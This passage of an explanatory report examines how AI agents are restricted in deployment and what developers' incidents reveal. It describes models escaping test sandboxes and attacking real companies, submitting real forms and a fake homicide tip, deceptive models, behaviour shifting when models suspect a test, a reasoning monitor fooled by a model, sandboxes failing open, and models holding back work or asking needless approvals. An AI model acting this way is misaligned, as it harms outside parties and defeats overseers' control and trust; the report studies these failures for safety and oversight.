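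This explanation works less well for security. The teams said they prioritized output quality and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to provide security as well. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing records, but an attacker who wants to steal them only needs the agent to read them and pass them on. In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

These restrictions limit what agents can do. A read-only agent leaves the repair to an engineer, and an agent that needs approval has to wait for it. Some teams also had to narrow what their agents did to meet the security and compliance rules of older systems. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations accept this loss of capability deliberately, but do not measure how large it is. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. This suggests a restricted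 agent can still be worth having, although the respondents had built the agents themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether the limits are tighter than they need to be. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online shop in late 2025. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that the ten-step limit reflects real weaknesses in the models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from usage data, that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang".

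Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the simulated shop, and Anthropic sells the use of its agents, so both have a commercial interest. Their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's evidence includes an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can run the tests and try again, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds without review.

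### How long coding agents run alone

Models have improved considerably since those tests. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

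The best usage data comes from coding agents, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic measured how long its agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study from outside the company, found a similar pattern. Most turns were short, but one in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes.

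OpenAI's figures show more work running in parallel. *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users of the coding agent Codex within OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, an average of at least two and a half agents running around the clock. Heavy use is less common elsewhere, but Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

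The tasks have grown too. Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that about a quarter of individual Codex users have delegated at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these lengths from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries. The estimates don't measure how long the agent ran.

Even an agent's actual running time can be a misleading guide to how much supervision it needs. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour overnight run in which agents built 11 features for a phone app. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or just under four hours, and the rest included builds, tests and idle time. An agent that waits all night for tests may need less supervision than one that sends 50 emails in a minute, so a deployer learns more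 from the number and kind of actions than from the hours.

Some individual runs last much longer. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee describes giving an agent full access to an empty code repository and letting it spend about 25 hours building a design tool. The employee calls this an experiment, not a production rollout. Because the repository was empty, the agent had no existing code to damage.

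*galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (2026) describes a software package that astronomers use to study how stars move in galaxies. An agent worked on the package alone for two weeks in summer 2026 while the maintainer was away. It could merge its own changes into a separate development branch once the automated tests passed, but it could not merge them into the main branch or change how those tests ran.

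The agent introduced several faults but found and fixed them all before the maintainer returned. It also misread an outdated rule, let its summary of the changes fall out of date, and once left merge conflict markers in the files, which a human reviewer would easily have noticed. The maintainer was pleased enough to let the arrangement continue for a few more weeks. It was acceptable for the agent to take hundreds of steps without a person because every change was reviewed before it reached the main version.

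### From approving actions to setting boundaries

Approving every action becomes impractical as agents do more. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers publish measures of how well they oversee such agents.

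Individual users also require approval for fewer actions as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic found that newer users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do it in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each action to watching for trouble. People who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

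For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. The researchers also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless.

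An experiment they cite is stronger evidence. 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Rules that participants wrote in advance were even worse at blocking such actions than reviewing each action or letting a model decide. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed those decisions until the agent was working.

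In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. More than half would never give an agent administrator rights (56.1%) or sensitive data (61.7%). These are stated preferences from individual practitioners, but they closely match the restrictions Pan and colleagues found in companies.

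Some users also want fewer interruptions. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that approval requirements depend on how risky and reversible an action is, and that deployers relax them only when an agent has proved reliable.

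*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help researchers run chains of computing jobs. An agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off other confirmations. The platform's developers have kept some approval rules on every type of action that changes the system's state.

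In the laboratory system of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves a whole series of experiments once, including its aim, method, samples and budget. The agent can then run the approved samples and repeat failed measurements, but it cannot exceed the budget, delete records or alter the log of its actions. A stop button halts the agent but not an injection the instrument has already started. A deployer that relies on a stop button therefore has to know which actions continue after someone presses it.

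### Banks, utilities and other businesses

Giving agents more freedom is less risky in software than in most other fields, because programmers can test changes and undo most of them. Outside software, evidence from 2026 suggests that people still make most of the important decisions.

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%), which are harder to check, than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic could not see what its customers did with the results, so it may have missed later reviews.

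*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of large companies by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Dynatrace found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. About half of the companies' agent projects were still trials or pilots. The 69% is a share of decisions, so it is not comparable with the 74% in the study by Pan and colleagues, which is a share of systems.

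Even the share of companies with agents in production is uncertain. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) collects estimates that range from 57.3%, in a survey by the agent-software company LangChain, to 2%, in a survey by the consultancy Capgemini that counted only deployment at scale. Because the estimates depend so much on what counts as deployment, these surveys can't show whether ordinary business agents now take more than ten steps alone.

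Named deployments show more clearly what companies allow agents to do. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reviews examples from banks, utilities, manufacturers and other businesses. At the US utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate the simulations used to plan the electrical grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. In both cases, the agents do a lot of work but have little authority. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies using the agents. The Duke Energy example comes from an Amazon press release and the DBS example from a Google Cloud blog post, and Amazon and Google both sell services for running agents.

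The ride-hailing company Lyft uses fewer fixed workflows than most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed. A Lyft employee told Lorica that overly scripted workflows stop agents from handling situations the developers did not foresee. Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to people but does not prescribe every step for the rest. For simple customer issues, employees who know the support work write the agents' prompts. Engineers review the prompts before deployment and provide the tools, including automatic checks for mistakes such as references to nonexistent tools.

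## From a developer's own tests to its own products

A finding changes an agent most directly when the company that makes the finding also develops the agent. A developer that finds a failure in its own model can retrain the model, rebuild the harness or hold back the release without anyone else's agreement. A customer that pays to use the same model, such as an insurance company, can change only its own harness and may never hear of the failure unless the developer publishes it.

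### A proof project that outgrew its harness

In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

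Anthropic's remedy was Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, and each statement had its own file so that agents did not edit the same text. A researcher then directed dozens of agents, which finished the proof in 11 days.

The second run, which Anthropic described in November, had 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher in charge. It needed a different harness because a single shared machine could not support more than about 100 agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It therefore gave each agent a sandbox on its own virtual machine and connected the agents to a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. One agent led the other 999. They finished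 in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first project and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

The sandboxes had no internet access. Each connected to the outside only through a gateway that passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. A classifier judged whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions without delaying them. Martin gives capacity as the reason for using separate machines, but they also made it harder for agents to lock one another out, as some had done on a shared machine in Anthropic's earlier multi-agent experiments.

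The new harness clearly solved the capacity problem, and Lean's check leaves no doubt that the proof is correct. The evidence that the agents coordinated better is weaker. They ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first project, so the harness alone doesn't explain their speed. The run also barely tested the containment, because the agents didn't need the internet for the proof and had little reason to try to get out. An AI agent that handles insurance has to reach the insurer's website, so its deployer can't simply copy this arrangement.

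### Tests that reached real companies

Agents have more reason to leave a sandbox when their task is to break into computers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

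In each of these runs, the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. One model attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

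Anthropic moved quickly once a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look for incidents. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, found the three incidents the next day and published its account within a week. But the earliest of them dated from April, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. After the January incident, six months had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem.

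ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies Irregular as the outside tester in the OpenAI and Meta incidents too. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, also during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, meaning the outside firms and environments that developers rely on to test models without the usual safeguards. The shared tester supports that view, but the incidents had different technical causes. OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. Correct network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's.

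### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the models. It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the prompt's claim that everything was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew much of this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

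Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers rerun a model from a chosen point in a trace after editing its input. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, continued much as before when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 proceeded significantly less often when its input included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic had highlighted a model that stopped on its own, but that may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of its reruns.

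The revision matters to anyone choosing a constraint because a deployer can't rely on instructions alone with a model like Mythos 5. If a false belief had been the whole problem, an accurate prompt would have solved it. Such a prompt might have worked on Opus 4.7, but probably not on Mythos 5. In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute later found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

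### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring hardening its other systems, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That work left out evaluations, especially those run in other firms' environments.

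After the incidents, Anthropic paused tests of unreleased models, moved its riskier cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to commit to new rules. They should run evaluations without internet access by default and verify before each one that access is off. They should also check that the task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it. Finally, they should phrase limits as instructions, telling the model not to use the internet instead of stating that it has no access. The instruction still applies even if somebody has misconfigured the network and the model does have access.

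A developer can also change how it trains the model, which a customer who rents the model can't do. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents, especially environments in which a model can succeed only by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several released models. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

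Anthropic then tested its defences on the incidents that had prompted them. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The successes are also weaker evidence because the designers already knew about the incidents, so failures they had never seen would make a better test.

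OpenAI set out its own plans for better security in late August and published an independent review of its incident by METR, ITPro reports.

### Cutting off the internet in internal tests

By October, Anthropic had found milder failures in other tests and in its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, submitted real forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on a web tool.

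Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two incidents. In one, a research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it submitted the real form instead. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

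Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Previously it had done so only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The cut-off will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. When Anthropic tested its new measures, they blocked every reported case, though it already knew about these cases.

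Developers normally run public web-search benchmarks on the live internet, so the decision led Anthropic to drop some public tests and take others offline. This may make its models harder to compare with other companies'. Anthropic will also learn less from its tests about how its models handle real websites. In its report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in customers' products, and the cases involved ordinary public pages, such as a tip form and a property map. An AI agent that fills in forms on insurers' websites will still encounter pages like these, so the company deploying it needs a rule about submitting forms and a way to enforce it.

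### Better scores from more suspicious models

A model may also find it easier to recognise an offline copy of a website as a test, and may behave differently if it does. This makes the most encouraging figures Anthropic has published harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping, so a well-behaved model had to give up on those. Each score is the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

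| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the margin of error on the lowest score is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the test can't separate Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. But starting from Mythos 5 exaggerates the trend, since Anthropic had described it in September as an outlier on tests of related behaviour. In a re-creation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the UK institute's test from one point in the trace, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

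Suspicion is a bigger difficulty. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model's overall score is an average over the scenarios in which it suspects a test and those in which it does not:

observed rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

Here s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is how often it leaves the sandbox when it suspects one, and r₂ is how often it leaves when it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and never left the sandbox in those. A score of 3.1% would then mean that it left in 31% of the remaining scenarios, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If the model rarely suspected a test in deployment, 31% would be the better guide to its behaviour there. But the same overall score is also possible if suspicion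 made no difference, in which case 3.1% would be the better guide.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable situations in real use.

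In a further experiment, telling an agent that it was being tested did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the test changed the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model that mistakes the sandbox scenarios for a test of hacking skill might therefore escape more often than it would in deployment, while one that sees them as a test of obedience might escape less often.

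Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Such rankings seem more trustworthy than the rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in production. A deployer can reasonably conclude that Mythos 5.2 is less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its sandbox, but should not use 3.1% to estimate how often this would happen in its own system. Separate scores for runs in which the model said it suspected a test would help, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

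### A release that OpenAI shelved

The most drastic change a developer can make is to withhold the model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

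OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market, which is stronger evidence that internal tests affect products than a written policy would be. The decision also protected every potential customer, whether or not they understood the failure.

It is less clear how the delay affected the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. When OpenAI identifies a failure mode, it often builds a fixed set of tests and tracks the results across model generations. The tests for GPT-6.2 cover behaviour similar to the problems reported in GPT-6.1, the shelved model, including whether agents bypass explicit denials and whether models mislead users about obstacles. Scores for both models on the same tests would show whether the later one had improved. To judge how strict OpenAI's own standard was, outsiders would also need to know the threshold that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

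### What developers choose to publish

A developer can study its own failures with access that few outsiders have. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, rerun its models from the middle of an attack and examine their internal activity. But it also decides what to publish and when, and it has products to sell. Its July account described its models' behaviour more favourably than later evidence supported, and it published the falling sandbox scores alongside a new product. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself, including the finding that its pre-release tests had given no warning of such severe behaviour.

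Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's account. Anthropic's models submitted the homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it on 28 September. The police published their own version of events on the day of Anthropic's October report. According to Search Engine Journal, their system had marked the tip as spam, and they found no sign of unauthorised access. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

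Such checks depend on the affected organisation knowing that something happened. The two organisations Anthropic first reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that there were no others. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert cited by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had further incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is plausible, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident, but it does not establish that any particular incident occurred.

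Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded to the October report by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. The same month, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access. This should make it harder to leave out awkward findings. But Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that a team of six can keep up with the volume of internal documents.

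### Advice for customers

Developers also pass findings to customers through their documentation, often as practical advice with little about the experiments behind it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's known quirks by symptom, so a company can start from what it observes. The model sometimes ends its turn before the work is finished, especially at lower effort settings, which make it think less. It may also start more subagents (agents that carry out parts of a task for the main one) than the work needs, ask for unnecessary approvals, or hold back routine work. For several of these problems, the guide includes suggested text to add to the system prompt.

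The advice is specific to one model and ready to use, so it is easier to act on than most research papers. The guide also includes a remedy that failed in Anthropic's testing. Instructing the model to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Companies that upgrade should also review their old prompts, because instructions written for an earlier model may not suit the new one.

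The guide's ten topics mostly concern cost, completeness and convenience, where customers are likely to notice problems themselves. The guide doesn't give the frequency with which the model oversteps its limits, so a company that wants to know this has to use other sources, such as the sandbox scores. The guide also describes early stopping only as happening "sometimes", so a company has to measure the rate on its own tasks.

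Some of the advice could work against the safety findings. The suggested text for early stopping asks the model to be persistent, but Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence, in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. An insurance company that adds this text should therefore test its agent both on requests it ought to finish and on requests it can't finish without breaking a rule, such as when the insurer's website blocks its access.

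## From published work to other companies

Apart from what developers tell their customers, a company that only deploys agents learns about failures mainly through joint research, shared software and reports of specific flaws.

### Joint research with companies

According to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo worked with UC Berkeley on MAST, the list of 14 failure modes. The bank's staff also co-wrote the study of production agents by Pan and colleagues.

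Such collaborations can help both sides. University researchers rarely see how a bank decides whether an agent is safe enough to launch. Colleagues at the bank can explain which failures would stop a launch and introduce the researchers to other practitioners. The bank's staff learn the results before publication, along with details that a paper leaves out, such as why the researchers merged two similar failure modes. But co-authorship alone doesn't show that the bank changed its own agents, and the traces behind MAST came from open-source systems working on test tasks.

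Companies without such contacts can use the published materials. Cemri and colleagues released the taxonomy, the labelled traces and the annotator, which uses a language model to label new traces. The insurance company could run the annotator on its own agent's traces, but these contain patient records. It would have to send the records to the labelling model's provider, or run a model on its own servers and check that model's labels against human labels.

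Public accounts of companies doing this are scarce. Few companies have a reason to publish their agents' failures, so private use may be more common. The best-documented case comes from IBM Research, which worked with the taxonomy's creators. Cemri and colleagues posted the first results in December 2025, nine months after the taxonomy appeared. In February 2026, Sebin, Jha and colleagues gave a fuller account in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*. They labelled 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work. In each trace, an agent had to diagnose faults in computer systems.

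| Model | Traces | Average recall | Failure modes per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The labels indicated a different repair for each model. Gemini-3-Flash often declared success after an inadequate check, so Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish. Kimi-K2 often stopped too early or failed to recognise that it was done, so they suggest stopping rules outside the model. GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of its traces, while Gemini-3-Flash never did.

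Comparing successful and failed runs also showed which failures to ignore. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. An engineer who fixed the most commonly labelled failure might have removed useful behaviour, because an agent sometimes has to check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering.

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect checking the strongest predictor of failure, but later list it among the failures an agent can recover from. They did not rerun the benchmark with their proposed repairs, and the improvements of up to 53% that they cite come from earlier experiments. The traces also came from a benchmark, not from a customer's systems. IBM's work therefore shows that a company can get specific engineering advice from the taxonomy, but not that the advice improved a deployed agent.

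Most practitioners will learn of the taxonomy from someone else's summary. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, uses its terms to diagnose failures. When an agent seems stuck in a loop, an engineer can check whether it is repeating steps or has restarted the conversation, since the remedies differ. But Meiklejohn also calls the systems in the study "production frameworks", and Hayes, in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, describes the data as production failure traces. Readers could easily conclude that companies' live agents fail 41% to 87% of the time.

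The headline of Hayes's article contains another error. In the published taxonomy, system design accounts for about 44% of labelled failures and problems between agents for another 32%. The two groups come close to 79% only when combined. A manager who read only the headline might rewrite every agent's instructions and leave the communication between agents unchanged.

### Anthropic's sandbox in GitLab's product

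A company can also get limits on its agents through software it already uses, without reading any research. GitLab sells a platform where programmers store, test and release code. Its Duo Agent Platform lets agents work on that code in automated jobs, which GitLab calls flows. GitLab builds in the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, an open-source program, to limit what a flow can reach.

According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the runtime intercepts each network request and compares its destination with a list of allowed domains. By default, the list contains only the machine itself and the GitLab services the flow needs. The agent can write to its working directory and a temporary directory, but it can't read the keys programmers use to log in to other machines.

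The sandbox works only if the software image that the job loads includes the runtime and the machine lets the job create the separate view of users and files that the runtime needs. GitLab's standard image includes the runtime, but customers can supply their own images. According to GitLab's documentation from May 2026, a flow that could not start the sandbox ran without it. The job log contained a warning, but the network rules no longer applied, so the agent could contact any destination its machine could reach.

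Engineers say that a safeguard like this fails open, meaning that the system carries on without it. A safeguard fails closed if the system stops instead. Suppose a company runs 10,000 flows a month and the sandbox can't start in 2% of them. If the sandbox fails closed, 200 flows fail, and the company would notice quickly and have to find out why. If it fails open, those 200 flows run unprotected and probably finish as usual. The company might never notice, because people have little reason to read the log of a flow that succeeded.

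Failing open keeps customers' work going, which matters because sandboxes themselves cause faults. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident on 3 June in which a change to the default configuration stopped projects that used it from starting flows while the sandbox was on. Projects with custom setups were unaffected. The fallback didn't help, presumably because the sandbox had started but blocked a connection that the flow needed.

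GitLab later added a setting, in version 19.6, that administrators can turn on to make a job fail if it can't start the sandbox. Individual projects can't turn the setting off. GitLab released version 19.2 in July 2026 and normally publishes a version each month, so the setting probably arrived in November, about ten months after the sandbox became generally available.

This setting only checks that the runtime's command is present, but a project that supplies its own image or setup script also controls which program that command runs. GitLab acknowledges that it can't guarantee isolation in those projects. It suggests also setting network restrictions outside the job, such as a firewall on the machine, which would still work if the sandbox did not.

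A company can therefore adopt a safeguard that is inactive in some or all of its jobs. GitLab warns in a guide to testing the sandbox that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected." GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* counts sandboxing among the measures that keep an agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If the sandbox is off, the company is relying on the remaining measures, perhaps without knowing it. A survey of only whether companies use a sandbox would count this company as protected, so the share of jobs in which the sandbox was active is a more useful figure.

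Shared software also needs adjustment. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed letting agents write anywhere in the standard temporary directory, because models naturally tried to use it. According to the current documentation, agents have that permission, and the sandbox's own settings are kept in a separate protected location. Customers can also loosen the network rules. One optional setting gives agents access to more than 100 domains for downloading software, but GitLab warns that an agent could use them to leak data.

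Other products, such as Crabbox, also support Anthropic's runtime, so an improvement in it can reach several products at once. So can a mistake.

### From a flaw report to a public notice

Software companies handle such mistakes through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before making it public. The process usually has five steps.

1. **Report.** The finder tells the vendor privately and includes enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
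2. **Triage.** The vendor reproduces the flaw, decides whether it counts as a vulnerability and rates its severity.
3. **Fix.** The vendor prepares a new version while the finder keeps the details private for an agreed period, often a few months.
4. **Public identifier.** An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared international catalogue.
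5. **Notice.** The vendor publishes an advisory that names the affected versions and the remedy.

When a flaw affects several vendors, a neutral coordinator can contact them all. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the example of the CERT Coordination Center in the US, which has done this since 1988. Under its process, no vendor can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

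A flaw in Anthropic's runtime went through all five steps in 2025. The runtime did not properly enforce network restrictions if a company's policy listed no allowed domains, so a company that left the list empty to block everything could have had less protection than one that allowed a few. An outside user reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that the CVE number was reserved on 2 December and published on 4 December, although the earlier steps may have taken longer.

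GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the company's public database of flaws, has the same date and includes thanks to the person who reported the flaw. Such databases let a scanner compare a company's installed software with the list of affected versions, so the company can get a warning without following security news. GitLab's own flows were probably never exposed to this flaw, because their list of allowed domains is never empty.

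Anthropic handled a later flaw in the same runtime differently. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* cites researchers who say the flaw had existed since 20 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 27 March 2026 and included the fix in a new version of Claude Code four days later. It reportedly did not request a CVE number or mention the flaw in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the problem before the researchers reported it. That may explain why it didn't credit them, but users still needed a warning. Without a CVE number, a scanner that relies on the CVE catalogue would not have alerted a company still using the old version.

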